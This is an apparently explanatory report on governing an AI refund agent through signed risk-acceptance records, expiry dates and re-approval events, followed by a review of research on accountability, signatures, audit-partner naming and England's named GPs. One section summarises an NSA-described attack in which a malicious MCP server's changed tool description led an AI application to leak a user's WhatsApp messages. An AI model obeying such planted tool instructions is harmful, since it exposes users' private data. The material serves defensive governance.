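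The stop procedure should state who can stop the agent, how, and what happens to its work afterwards. Darapaneni and colleagues ask who holds the kill switch, what stops the agent automatically and which of its actions are reversible. CMS requires a contingency plan for each system and an exercise in which staff walk through it. The exercise may reveal problems such as a contact number that nobody answers at weekends.

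The record then names the business, technical and security owners. Australian agencies need only one owner for each use of AI, who can also be its assessing or approving officer. Darapaneni and colleagues want signatures from a governance officer and an engineering owner, plus a council for the most serious items. Under that arrangement, the person who wanted the agent might never sign. It makes sense for each owner to sign for the accuracy of their own part and for the accepting official to sign for the decision.

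The last fields are the official's name and signature, the date and the expiry date. The table shows which fields have official backing. "Required" means the US or Australian government requires the field from at least some of its own agencies. None of these rules binds a private retailer. "Recommended" fields come from guidance or the template, and "inferred" fields are supported only by the reasons above.

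| Field | Status | Nearest source |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and model version | Inferred | CMS |
| Tools, versions and permissions | Recommended | NSA, Darapaneni and colleagues |
| Purpose | Required | Digital Transformation Agency |
| Forbidden uses | Inferred | NIST, through its conditions |
| Harms and who bears them | Required | Digital Transformation Agency |
| Controls and evidence | Required | NIST, CMS |
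| Residual rating | Required | Digital Transformation Agency |
| Residual estimate as a range of numbers | Inferred | Darapaneni and colleagues |
| Alternatives without AI | Required | Digital Transformation Agency |
| Rejected controls | Inferred | NIST, through its reasons for accepting deficiencies |
| Dissent | Inferred | Digital Transformation Agency, in its old pilot form |
| Conditions | Required | NIST |
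| Stop procedure | Recommended | Darapaneni and colleagues |
| Three separate owners | Inferred | Digital Transformation Agency, which requires one |
| Accepting official, signature and date | Required | NIST, CMS |
| Expiry date or review frequency | Required | NIST |

### A completed record for the refund agent

A short record for the refund agent might look like this. A real one would give people's names as well as their jobs.

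| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Refund agent, release 3.2, with the model and instructions that the retailer tested on 16 November 2026 |
| Tools | Order database: reads only orders with an open refund request. Payments: up to £200 each. Email: another company's MCP server, version 2.4, writes only to the address on the order |
| Purpose | To decide and pay refunds under the returns policy |
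| Forbidden uses | Offering compensation, changing orders, handling gift returns |
| Harms | To the retailer: undeserved refunds, theft by hijackers. To customers: wrongful refusals, delays, leaked orders |
| Controls and evidence | History and policy checks: 40 of 1,000 undeserved test requests passed both. Limit of £40,000 in any 24 hours: blocked every test payment above it. Hijacking tests: 300 attempts, no success |
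| Residual estimate | Wrong payments: about four a month (range one to nine), costing £9,600 a year. Hijacking: up to £40,000 in 24 hours, between once a year and once in fifty years in the head of security's judgement. Delays: about 400 customers a month. Leak: likelihood unknown. Wrongful refusals: rate unknown |
| Rejected alternatives | Processing all refunds by hand: about 1,700 hours a month. Letting gift recipients supply an email address: would let the agent write to strangers |
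| Dissent | The head of customer service objects to spending 83 staff hours a month on gift returns, and would agree if another budget paid for them |
| Conditions | No more than 20,000 requests a month. Customers can appeal to a person. Staff measure wrongful refusals by 31 January 2027 |
| Stop procedure | The head of customer service or the engineer on call disables the agent, and staff take over refunds. Last rehearsal: 21 November 2026 |
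| Owners | Business: head of customer service. Technical: engineering manager. Security: head of security |
| Accepting official | Operations director |
| Signed and expires | 1 December 2026 to 31 May 2027, or earlier if a listed event occurs |

The range for wrong payments is 4% of the 30 to 230 errors the agent might make each month before the checks. The true range is somewhat wider because the 4% is also an estimate.

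The payment limit applies to "any 24 hours" because hijackers could get around a limit that reset at midnight. If they sent £10,000 an hour from 8 p.m. to 4 a.m., they could take £40,000 before midnight and £40,000 after, so the limit wouldn't reduce the £80,000 loss.

"Rate unknown" is useful to the operations director, even though it looks like a defect in the record. It shows that nobody has measured one of the main harms to customers, and the conditions set a date for measuring it. If the form had accepted only "low", "medium" or "high", someone would have felt pressure to guess.

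The retailer can also use the figures to notice when the agent goes beyond what the director accepted, even if nobody has changed the agent. Staff would struggle to find four bad payments among 20,000 requests, but the history check should stop about 90 undeserved refunds a month. If it stopped more than about 200, the agent's error rate would probably be above the range in the record.

### A version that binds nobody

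The same director could have signed this instead:

> Customer Operations acknowledges that AI systems carry inherent risks, confirms that appropriate controls are in place and accepts the residual risk as medium. It will review this position periodically.

This statement doesn't name a person, a tool or a date. The engineers could replace the model, raise the cap to £2,000 and connect the agent to the payroll, and nobody could show that they had gone beyond it. After a leak, the retailer could cite the statement as proof that the department accepted the risk, even if nobody in the department had heard of that risk.

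A good way to test a record is to give it to an outsider with the agent's current settings and ask whether the two match. If the completed record didn't match, the outsider could find out in minutes, whereas the boilerplate would match almost any agent.

People have reasons besides saving time to prefer boilerplate. Attackers could learn from a frank record where the agent is weak, and a customer's lawyer could use it to help prove that the retailer knew about a danger. NIST deals with the first problem by having agencies mark and protect documents that describe vulnerabilities. The Digital Transformation Agency tells officials to record only the subject of any legal advice, because copying the advice could waive legal privilege and force the agency to disclose it.

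A company can follow both practices by putting technical weaknesses and legal advice in restricted annexes. It should keep the estimate of harm in the acceptance itself, because otherwise the official would be signing for an unknown risk.

### Why three years is too long for an agent

At CMS, an authorisation usually lasts three years unless the system undergoes a major change, such as a hardware or software upgrade, a security breach, or a change in what information it collects or how it processes that information. The system's owner must still complete control assessments, penetration tests and a recertification every year.

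Three years is still a long time for an agent. A three-year authorisation signed on the day Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) would run until November 2027. Even security advice about the protocol becomes outdated quickly. The NSA's May 2026 guidance analysed the November 2025 specification, and a new version came out in July, according to *OWASP Has Mapped MCP Risk. Enterprises Still Have to Govern It* (2026) by Obot, which sells software for managing MCP servers.

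The exception for major changes should solve this problem, but only if someone recognises those changes. Under NIST's definition, a change is significant if it is likely to substantively affect a system's security or privacy. Engineers can often predict what a database upgrade will do, but they are less able to predict how an agent will behave with a new model, so they could honestly classify the model change as routine.

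Some changes also happen outside the organisation. The Digital Transformation Agency's AI policy, on the same page as its *10. Human-centred values*, advises officials to watch for changes that suppliers make and suggests using contracts to get information about updates. The retailer should ask the email company for a clause that requires this information. An honest supplier would comply, but such a clause would not have made the attacker who impersonated Postmark disclose the backdoor.

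NIST's "authorization to use", which covers another organisation's system, needs no expiry date. The customer's acceptance continues as long as the provider's authorisation meets federal and organisational policies, and the provider must report significant changes. This may work between two federal agencies, but it is a poor model for an MCP server whose operator has no such authorisation and no duty to report changes to the customer.

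A fixed date is still useful because it catches changes that don't trigger a review, such as a slow rise in the number of requests. It also catches forgotten agents, provided their access ends unless someone renews it. Australian agencies must review high-risk uses at least every 12 months. The six-month period for the refund agent is a judgement based on how recently the retailer started using the agent and how little the retailer knows about wrongful refusals.

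### Tools that change after approval

The NSA warns that an approved MCP server can change without a new review. Many MCP products ask for a user's consent before connecting to an account, but some cannot store that consent. A later change to the server may be a harmless improvement, but the user may not hear about it either way.

The NSA describes a case in which researchers demonstrated an attack on users of a trusted MCP tool for WhatsApp. They connected a second, malicious server to the same AI application. The server's tool description looked harmless at installation but changed to a malicious instruction after the server's second use. The new description caused the application to expose the user's WhatsApp messages through the trusted tool.

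A tester who tried the malicious server once would have approved it. The WhatsApp tool never changed, and its record could have been completely accurate without protecting anyone, because the danger came from another tool on the same agent. Adding or changing a tool should therefore reopen the acceptance for the whole agent.

A server can also become more dangerous when its owner puts it to a new use. The NSA gives the example of a simple server that provides weather information for a location. A developer might deploy it without restrictions, and someone might later use it to process sensitive data about people at that location. Nobody would have reviewed the server closely when it was first deployed.

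The NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact inputs and the identities involved. It also advises organisations to scan their networks regularly for MCP servers and compare each scan with the last. These measures help people find a changed tool, but they don't stop an agent from using it in the meantime.

To stop the agent, a company needs software that checks each tool against the acceptance record before allowing a call, much as Microsoft's software does with its approved contracts. Obot reports that the July 2026 version of the protocol leaves enforcement to the people who build the systems, but puts the tool's name where a gateway can check it without opening the whole message. Obot makes such a gateway, so it has an interest in emphasising the protocol's lack of enforcement. But it is right that an inventory from an approval review is only "a record of a past state", and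 the same is true of a signed acceptance.

Such a comparison still misses code changes that leave the description the same. The NSA advises running MCP servers locally where possible, particularly for private data. If the retailer ran the email server itself, the code would change only when one of its engineers installed an update. But the engineers would have to keep up with security patches, which the email company now does.

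### Events that should reopen the decision

Along with an expiry date, a signed acceptance needs a list of events that end it early. The third column lists steps the retailer could take until someone makes a new decision.

| Event | Basis | What the retailer does meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| A new model or new instructions | Inferred, though NIST lists new and upgraded applications | Keeps the old version running while testing the new one |
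| A changed tool or tool description | Inferred from the NSA's warning | Blocks that tool |
| A new tool or wider permissions | Darapaneni and colleagues | Leaves the new access off |
| A security incident | NIST, CMS | Stops the agent or removes the affected tool |
| Results outside the accepted range | NIST, through its thresholds | Lowers the refund cap to £50 |
| A failure of monitoring | NIST | Has staff approve every payment |
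| A new accepting official | NIST | Keeps the existing conditions and expiry date |
| The departure of an owner | Inferred | Gives the deputy the off switch for up to a week |

When a US official responsible for accepting risk leaves, the successor reviews the evidence and signs a new decision if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, the successor can start a fresh review or let the existing authorisation continue under new conditions without extending its expiry date. This prevents the successor from renewing an authorisation just to clear a backlog.

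The departure of other owners also matters, although NIST doesn't list it. For the refund agent, the estimate of how often a hijacking might happen is based on the head of security's judgement. If that person leaves, the successor may think the range is far too optimistic, and the operations director would want to know.

### The cost of signing again

Signing for every change would be impractical. If the refund agent's model changes four times a year and each of its three tools changes twice a month, that one agent needs 76 signatures a year. A company with fifty similar agents would need 3,800, about 15 every working day, and an official who signs that often will soon stop reading what they sign.

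Automatic suspension takes less attention because software does the comparing and people step in only when something differs. The main drawback is false alarms. If the email company corrects a spelling mistake in a tool description, the tool stops working until somebody checks the change. The retailer can limit the disruption by suspending the tool instead of the agent, so customers still get their refunds and only the confirmation emails are late.

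Freezing approved versions can also keep a known weakness in place. The NSA describes a flaw in MCP Inspector, a program for testing MCP servers, that let attackers run their own code on the machine. Version 0.14.1 fixed it, but a company that required an official's signature for every update would have stayed exposed while it waited. The technical owner should be able to install an urgent security patch at once, with the security owner reviewing it within a day or two.

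Another way to reduce the work is to match the review to the risk. Australia does this with a short assessment for low-risk uses and senior oversight for high-risk ones. When officials recheck an assessment after a material change, its Digital Transformation Agency requires a new approval only if the assessment itself changes. NIST similarly limits the new review to the controls that the change affects, and reuses earlier test results where possible.

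For the refund agent, the security owner could approve a spelling correction alone. The operations director would sign again if the agent gained permissions, the estimated harm rose or a loss moved from the retailer to its customers. People in a hurry would then have a reason to call a change minor, so the director should review a sample of the changes that others have approved. The level of review also has to rise when a tool is put to a new use, or the NSA's weather server would stay in the lowest tier while handling sensitive data.

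NIST lets organisations replace the expiry date with "ongoing authorization". After a full initial review, the official receives continuous monitoring data and confirms at set intervals that the risk is still acceptable. NIST warns that this isn't practical if a substantial part of the monitoring is manual. It also lets organisations move a system to ongoing authorization one part at a time. The retailer could use this approach for refund payments, which software can count, and keep a fixed expiry date for the email tool, whose code it can't see.

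## Whether being held to account improves judgement

The argument for naming owners and having someone sign assumes that the owner knows the risk, can change it, and expects to answer for what happens. It then claims that expecting to answer improves the owner's judgement, and that fewer people are harmed as a result.

A company can check the first three steps itself, for example by phoning the owner on a Saturday evening. The fourth step, that people judge better when they expect to answer for their decisions, is a psychological claim that researchers have tested in experiments. If it is wrong, the retailer still knows whom to call when the refund agent misbehaves, but naming an owner doesn't improve that person's decisions.

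### Who is asking, and when

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research showing that accountability can weaken biases, strengthen them or make no difference, depending on the circumstances. According to Wilkins's (2019) summary of that review, in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, the benefits are usually largest when people know, before they decide, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know.

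Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind much of this work, told Government Executive (2017) that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice". He added that for accountability to help, people also need to respect the audience and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

An earlier experiment illustrates these conditions. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their views on four disputed policies, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants answered anonymously. The others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some of them knew that this person was liberal or conservative, and the rest knew nothing about the person's views. Half the participants wrote down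 their thoughts before taking a position and half did so afterwards.

Scorers then rated the thoughts from 1 to 7 for complexity, meaning how many sides of an issue a person considered and how well the person connected them. Someone who only called capital punishment barbaric scored 1, while someone torn between wanting to punish terrible crimes and fearing the execution of an innocent person scored 3.

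| Whom the person expected to answer to | Complexity of thoughts written before taking a position | Complexity of thoughts written afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Accountability clearly improved thinking in only one of the six accountable groups, the people who faced an unknown audience and hadn't yet taken a position. People who knew the audience's views and hadn't yet taken a position tended to move towards those views. On a seven-point scale of liberalism, they averaged about 5.5 before a liberal and 4.4 before a conservative, compared with 4.8 when they answered to nobody. Among people who had already taken a position, those who expected to justify it thought in simpler terms than those who didn't, mostly because they collected reasons why they were right.

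The improvement was modest, about half a point. More complex thinking isn't necessarily more accurate, and opinions on capital punishment can't be marked right or wrong. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite other experiments in which accountability made people estimate probabilities more accurately and take contrary evidence more seriously. They also cite experiments in which it made people more easily distracted by uninformative details, or more averse to risk in general.

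The retailer's operations director is unlikely to be in the one group that benefited. They probably know that the chief executive wants the refund agent running before Christmas, so the easy response is to agree. Professionals can respond this way too. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting with staff from several advertising agencies, in which accountability sometimes led managers to emphasise the information most acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information.

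The retailer could try to recreate the better conditions by telling the director, before they open the evidence, that a respected colleague from another division will question them about the decision, and choosing that colleague only afterwards. This would take an hour or two of two people's time. It wouldn't help if the company had already announced the launch date, because the director would be defending a decision that was effectively made.

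### Answering for the process or the result

People can be held accountable for how they reached a decision (process accountability) or for how it turned out (outcome accountability). If a director studied the evidence on the refund agent and imposed a daily limit, but the agent was then hijacked, the director would do well on process and badly on outcome.

Outcomes are a poor guide to how well someone handled a rare risk. If hijackings happen once in ten years on average, a director who signs to accept the risk for six months has about a 95% chance of seeing none, whether or not they read the evidence. Judging directors by results would therefore reward nearly all the careless ones.

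People can also manipulate results. Tetlock and Mellers describe how managers at the food company Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, changed the timing of shipments and paid for services they hadn't yet received. This produced steady growth on paper at a cost to the company.

Process accountability can turn into a ritual. People may put their effort into looking rigorous, and reviewers who share their outlook may approve the work with little scrutiny. A complete acceptance record could result from careful thought or from copying last year's answers.

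Experiments give process accountability some support. Tetlock and Mellers count a 1996 paper by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates among those in which accountability improved probability estimates. But according to Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017), that paper also found that people who had to justify their process used irrelevant information as well as relevant information. In their own tests, published as *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, Hoffmann and colleagues found no effect on either.

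The type of task may explain some of the disagreement. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made judgements from several cues. Process accountability led to better judgements than outcome accountability when each cue counted separately, but not in more complex tasks, where the meaning of one cue depended on the others. The researchers' explanation is that having to justify a process improves step-by-step analysis but doesn't help people recognise a pattern as a whole.

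This is a problem for anyone judging an AI agent, because the risk of one tool often depends on the others, as with the refund agent's order database and email tool. A director who carefully justified each tool in turn could still miss the risk they create together. However, the participants in these studies judged alone, while the director can draw on three owners and their reports.

Accountability can also change which mistakes people make without reducing how many they make. Tetlock and Mellers illustrate this with three imaginary forecasters who are equally good at detecting nuclear weapons programmes but differ in how much evidence they need before raising an alarm. The forecaster who needs the least evidence misses few programmes but accuses many innocent countries. If the retailer blames its head of security for leaks and nobody for late refunds, it can expect fewer leaks and more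 late refunds, without anyone getting better at telling a safe agent from a dangerous one.

Most real systems mix the two kinds of accountability, according to *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a handbook chapter. Some financial firms, for example, reward traders for profits but can dismiss a trader who makes "too much money" by breaking the firm's risk limits. The retailer could judge the refund agent's risk owners on outcomes for wrong payments, which are frequent enough to measure, and on process for hijackings.

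### Supervising an automated system

An agent's owner mostly supervises work that software does, so automation bias can affect the owner as well as the clerks who review refunds. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did simulated flight tasks, half of them with an automated aid that told them when to act. The aid did not flag six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

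On six other events, the aid gave wrong instructions. The students followed them 3.92 times on average, even though they knew that their gauges were always accurate and the aid was not. They still responded correctly to more events overall than the students without the aid, about 89 out of 100 compared with 84.

Accountability seems to reduce this bias among students. Wilkins reports that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people who expected to answer for their performance missed fewer events and wrongly followed fewer instructions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* tested 52 undergraduates on a simulated combat task, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more identification errors only among students who were not held accountable.

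In *Automation Bias*, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put professional pilots through simulated flights in modern cockpits and found that making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots already answer for their flights, so being held accountable by an experimenter may have added little. The pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but conscientious people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. If feeling accountable is what matters, entering someone's name in a register won't do much unless they take the role seriously.

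Wilkins ran one of the few experiments in which people worked alongside an automated agent instead of monitoring one. Forty participants played a simulation where they could share resources with the agent. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half heard that nobody was collecting data. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, by León, Chiou and Wilkins, describes a matching experiment with 40 people and an AI agent. Its main result was that accountability increased resource sharing.

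In Wilkins's data, the groups differed significantly on three of 11 measures: the resources shared, the player's score and the agent's score. The combined score of player and agent didn't differ significantly, so accountability changed how people behaved without clearly improving what the pair achieved. Wilkins measured accountability by how prepared people felt to justify their decisions, and the accountable group didn't feel significantly more prepared. The groups also differed in whether they believed anyone was recording them, so either believing they were being watched or having to give reasons could explain the change in behaviour.

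Wilkins also points out that nobody knows how long such effects last, because most of the experiments are short. This is a serious gap for naming owners, because the head of customer service has to care about the refund agent's logs for much longer than the hour or so that a student in an experiment has to stay alert. The logs still matter in month five, after four months in which nothing went wrong.

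Accountability could distort how an official uses automated advice. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, by Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, notes that people who anticipate a third party's preferences sometimes make worse decisions. An operations director might ignore a good automated fraud monitor because a human expert's opinion would sound better to the board, or trust a bad monitor because it produces impressive charts.

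Changing the system may be easier than changing the person. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares Airbus and Boeing and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users. A screen that showed clerks the evidence before the agent's recommendation might improve their attention more than a reminder that they are accountable, though that would need testing too.

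### Obeying access rules

Researchers have also studied whether accountability stops employees from looking at records they have no legitimate reason to open. Vance, Lowry and Eggett (2013), in *Using Accountability to Reduce Access Policy Violations in Information Systems*, identify four features of computer systems that make users feel more accountable, including making them identifiable and making them aware that the system logs what they do.

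In later work, Vance's team added such features to screen designs for a records system and surveyed more than 300 people who used that system daily at a large organisation. The employees read scenarios with different versions of the screens and said what they would do. According to TheorizeIt's *Accountability theory*, the designs reduced their intentions to break the access policy, without threats or extra training.

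The participants were employees considering a system they knew, which is an advantage over students playing a game. But people's answers may not match their behaviour, particularly when they're asked whether they would break a rule. The finding also concerns obedience more than judgement. An employee who opens a neighbour's file usually knows it's forbidden, whereas a director deciding about the refund agent may not know whether the risk is acceptable. Vance's results are more relevant to a manager tempted to connect an unapproved MCP server than to the director.

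### What a signature adds

A signature might make people more careful or more honest than a name in a register would, but the best-known evidence for this idea has been discredited. In 2012 researchers reported that people were more honest on a form if they signed a declaration of truth before filling it in instead of afterwards. Their paper combined two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, and a field experiment with 13,488 customers of a car insurer. Collins recounts in *A default of disbelief* that customers who signed first declared 10.25% more miles driven. Since drivers have a reason to understate their mileage, the researchers took the higher figure as a sign of honesty.

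*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) then reported six studies with 5,794 people in total, run by a team that included all five of the original authors. In the largest laboratory study, a direct repeat of one of the 2012 experiments, 1,235 people reported their own scores and travel expenses on a tax form and were paid accordingly. Signing first had no detectable effect on how many people cheated, how much they cheated or what expenses they claimed.

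Kristal and colleagues also re-examined the insurance data and found that the two groups' average odometer readings already differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began. Random assignment of so many customers should have made such a gap almost impossible. The journal's retraction notice for the 2012 paper is dated 13 September 2021, according to Many Co-Authors' *Living #100*.

The failed finding was about where people sign, so it doesn't prove that signatures don't work, although people sometimes cite this episode as proof. Kristal and colleagues explicitly make no claim about signing compared with not signing. They had two comparisons between a signature at the bottom and no signature, which found no difference, and one unpublished experiment in which signing first reduced dishonesty compared with no declaration at all.

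Two field tests address the question a little more directly, because they added a signature to a tax form instead of moving an existing one. In Guatemala, an extra signature prompt did not increase tax collection. In the United States, vendors who signed an added prompt at the start reportedly declared higher sales, though the published account gives little statistical detail. Several laboratory experiments have also found that people cheat less after making an honesty pledge than when they make no pledge.

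All these studies measure whether people lie for money about something they know. They are relevant when the retailer's three owners sign for the accuracy of their own parts of the acceptance record, since the head of customer service, for example, knows whether staff rehearsed the stop procedure. They have little relevance to the operations director, whose most likely failing is to sign without thinking hard enough.

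In their 1989 experiment, Tetlock and colleagues had the accountable participants sign their names after stating their positions, to make them feel more personally accountable. But these participants also expected a recorded conversation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of signing from the effect of having to face someone.

### Deciding whether to stop what one has approved

Signing an acceptance may make the next decision worse. In *Escalation of Commitment*, Kelly and Milkman describe people's tendency to put more into a course of action they have chosen, even when the evidence suggests giving it up. In Barry Staw's classic 1976 experiment, business students played executives who divided research money between parts of a company. When the chosen part did badly, students who had made the first choice themselves gave it more money in the next round than those who had inherited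 the choice.

Accountability can make people more likely to put more resources into a failing policy. Tetlock and colleagues cite a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which people did this most when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. In some other experiments, people who had to justify themselves were quicker to cut their losses. The danger is greatest when admitting the mistake would threaten the person who made it.

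Suppose the history check stops 300 undeserved refunds in March, when the range the director accepted in December implied no more than about 200. The agent may be making more errors, or fraudsters may be attempting more fraud. The director has a reason to prefer the second explanation, because the first suggests that they approved something they shouldn't have. They may be right, but their confidence in that explanation is weaker evidence for it than a newcomer's would be.

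Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared ways to make people more responsive to evidence that a decision is failing. The three most effective were making a bad outcome less threatening, setting minimum targets in advance that would trigger a change of policy if missed, and judging people on their process instead of the outcome.

The retailer can use all three. If the acceptance record includes a rule that cuts the refund cap to £50 once the history check stops more than 200 refunds in a month, the losses can shrink without the director having to admit anything. The chief executive can treat a pause as a normal event and judge the director on whether they followed the record's conditions. These measures need to be in place before March, because a director who sets the threshold after seeing the figures could easily choose a higher one, such as 350.

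It would also help to have someone who didn't sign the original acceptance decide whether to restart the agent after a breach of the accepted range. Any of the three owners should still be able to stop it. The person deciding on a restart will know less about the agent and may be too cautious, because they get no credit for its success. The director should therefore present the case for restarting, including the theory about fraudsters.

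## Whether naming and signing changed results in other professions

Most experiments on accountability are short, but some professions have worked for years under rules that attach one person's name to a team's work. Researchers have measured what happened when auditors had to sign their reports and when older patients in England got a named doctor. In both cases, the name was added to a system that already had managers and procedures, as it is when the retailer names an owner for the refund agent.

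### Auditors who sign their reports

In an audit, an outside accounting firm checks a company's accounts. One of the firm's partners, the engagement partner, leads the team and is responsible for its conclusions, but in some countries the report used to carry only the firm's name. Some regulators argued that publishing the partner's name would make partners take more care and let investors look up their record. The accounting firms replied that partners already faced inspections and lawsuits, so naming them would mainly encourage unnecessary checks and raise fees.

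Nobody can observe audit quality directly, so researchers look for signs of it in company accounts. A common sign is discretionary accruals, roughly the part of reported profit that depends on accounting judgements and that the company's circumstances don't explain. For example, a company can report a higher profit by assuming that nearly all its customers will pay their bills. Unusually large discretionary accruals suggest that the auditor let managers distort the figures, though they can have innocent causes.

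In the UK, partners have had to sign audit reports for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared British companies before the rule and in its first year, and also compared them with companies in the US and other European countries. After the rule, discretionary accruals fell, and so did companies' tendency to meet an earnings threshold, which can be a sign of manipulation. Auditors also expressed reservations about the accounts more often, and their fees rose.

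The effect was large. In one comparison, discretionary accruals fell by 0.041, nearly half the standard deviation in a later sample of US companies. But the signature rule came into force soon after the 2008 financial crisis and alongside other requirements of the same Companies Act. Comparing Britain with other countries removes the effect of the crisis only if the crisis affected them all in the same way.

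*The facade of accountability* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about the British rule. It compares UK companies with those in four European markets that had required signatures earlier, and finds that discretionary accruals rose in the UK after the change. Managers also did more "real" earnings management, which means changing business decisions, such as when to spend money, to improve reported figures. The paper attributes this to companies using the signature as a symbol of rigour while continuing to manipulate their earnings. Researchers can't establish that motive from accounts, but the result shows how much the answer can depend on the choice of comparison.

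The Netherlands had no tradition of personal signatures before it adopted a similar requirement. In *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner signature mandate*, Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014) compared Dutch audits from before and after the change with each other and with UK audits, since the UK introduced signatures at a different time. They detected no substantial change on any of several measures. They acknowledge that this can't prove there was no effect, but their calculations suggest that any effect was too small to matter economically. As in the British studies, something else could have affected one country and not the other.

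### The American compromise

The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), first raised the idea of a signature rule in 2009. After years of objections from accounting firms, it instead required firms to name the partner on a separate form, filed within 35 days after the audit report first appears in an official filing. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rules to Require Disclosure* (2016) explains that the regulator moved the names out of the report partly to address concerns about lawsuits against partners. American partners still sign only the firm's name on the report.

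The rule applied to reports issued from 31 January 2017. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared thousands of companies' last audits before the rule with their first audits after it. Discretionary accruals fell, as did a score that predicts misstated accounts. However, auditors' opinions on companies' internal controls seemed to become less accurate, and audit fees rose.

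Accounts change from year to year anyway, so the researchers needed a comparison with companies that the rule shouldn't have affected. They used large companies that had already identified their audit partner at a shareholders' meeting and put a recording or transcript online as one comparison group, and companies whose audit reports came out in the seven months before the rule began as another.

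Compared with these groups, companies newly subject to the rule showed no significant change on eight of nine measures of audit quality. The ninth, how promptly companies recognise bad news in their earnings, improved. Fees rose by about 4% relative to companies that had already named their partners, but not significantly relative to the other group.

Because a study can miss a real effect by chance, the researchers also calculated how large a missed effect might be. For discretionary accruals, the 95% confidence interval in one comparison ran from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014, which made even an improvement half as large as the British one unlikely. Chan Li worked on both studies, so the difference in results isn't simply a disagreement between rival teams.

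The main weakness of the American study is its short period. Companies usually take two or three years to discover and correct a serious misstatement, so the researchers had to rely on predictions of misstatements rather than actual corrections. *Does the Disclosure of an Audit Engagement Partner's Name Improve the Audit* (2021) follows companies for up to three years after the rule. It concludes that the rule probably improved audits, but the support for this is weak because the improvement wasn't statistically significant in the comparison with UK companies.

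Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, also reported better audits and higher fees in the rule's first year. They compared companies with themselves a year earlier. Cunningham's team found much the same pattern with that method, but most of it disappeared once they added the comparison groups.

### Why the audit studies disagree

One possible explanation is that signing a report affects people more than being named on a form. Another is that American partners were already so exposed to lawsuits and inspections that naming them had no further effect. The UK doesn't allow class actions, in which many investors sue together, so British partners may have had less to fear before the signature rule.

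Canada offers a better test because it introduced three ways of identifying partners at different times and for different companies. From December 2008, auditors in Quebec had to put the partner's permit number in the report. Later, auditors of Canadian companies that were also listed in the US had to identify the partner on the American form. Finally, auditors of the remaining companies had to put the partner's name in the report. *Engagement partner identification format and audit quality* (Bédard, Brousseau and Sirois, 2024) therefore compares Canadian companies with one another, instead of with companies in countries with different laws and economies.

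The study used eight measures of audit quality in four tests, including one of the longer-term effect of permit numbers. Three of the 32 results were statistically significant, all of them improvements. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce one or two, so three is little evidence of a general effect.

The Canadian results count against the idea that the studies disagree because the form of identification differed. So do the Dutch results, since Dutch partners had to sign. Canadian auditors also work under less strict regulation than American ones, which leaves more room for improvement. The most likely explanation is that the results of the British study and the simpler American ones reflect other changes that happened at the same time. A real effect in Britain is still possible, but the evidence is much weaker than it looked in 2013.

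Naming might still help in some cases. Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence that discretionary accruals fell at companies with weak internal controls or a high risk of lawsuits. But they tested 11 characteristics of companies and auditors against several measures, so some of these results could be due to chance.

### England's named doctors

In April 2014, England's National Health Service began requiring general practices to offer every patient aged 75 or over a "named accountable GP" (general practitioner, or family doctor). The named doctor took lead responsibility for making sure the patient received the right health and social care. One aim was continuity of care, where patients see the same doctor over time.

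The rule giving patients aged 75 and over a named doctor started everywhere at once, so there were no practices without it for comparison. Comparing 80-year-olds with 70-year-olds would be misleading because older people tend to need more care. In *Effect of a national requirement to introduce named accountable general practitioners*, Barker, Lloyd and Steventon (2016) instead used regression discontinuity, which looks for a sudden jump at the age where the rule begins to apply. The Health Foundation, the charity where they worked, explains that people's health needs don't usually change suddenly on a birthday. A jump in continuity of care at 75 would therefore probably be due to the named doctor, whereas a steady rise with age could have many causes.

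The researchers had records for 255,469 patients at 200 practices. The share with a named GP jumped from 3.5% just below the age of 75 to 79.8% just above it. They measured continuity as the share of each patient's contacts that were with the doctor the patient saw most often. A patient who saw one doctor three times out of five would score 0.6.

Continuity did not jump at 75. The estimated effect over nine months was 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.02. How often patients saw or phoned GPs didn't change significantly, nor did referrals to specialists. Cholesterol tests dropped at 75, but a similar drop had appeared the year before the rule.

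This is stronger evidence than most of the audit studies provide, because the patients on either side of the age cutoff were so similar and the interval is so narrow. But the researchers knew only patients' years of birth, so they had to leave out everyone who turned 75 in 2014 and extend the trends across that gap. They also couldn't tell which doctor was the named one, and they didn't measure patients' health or satisfaction.

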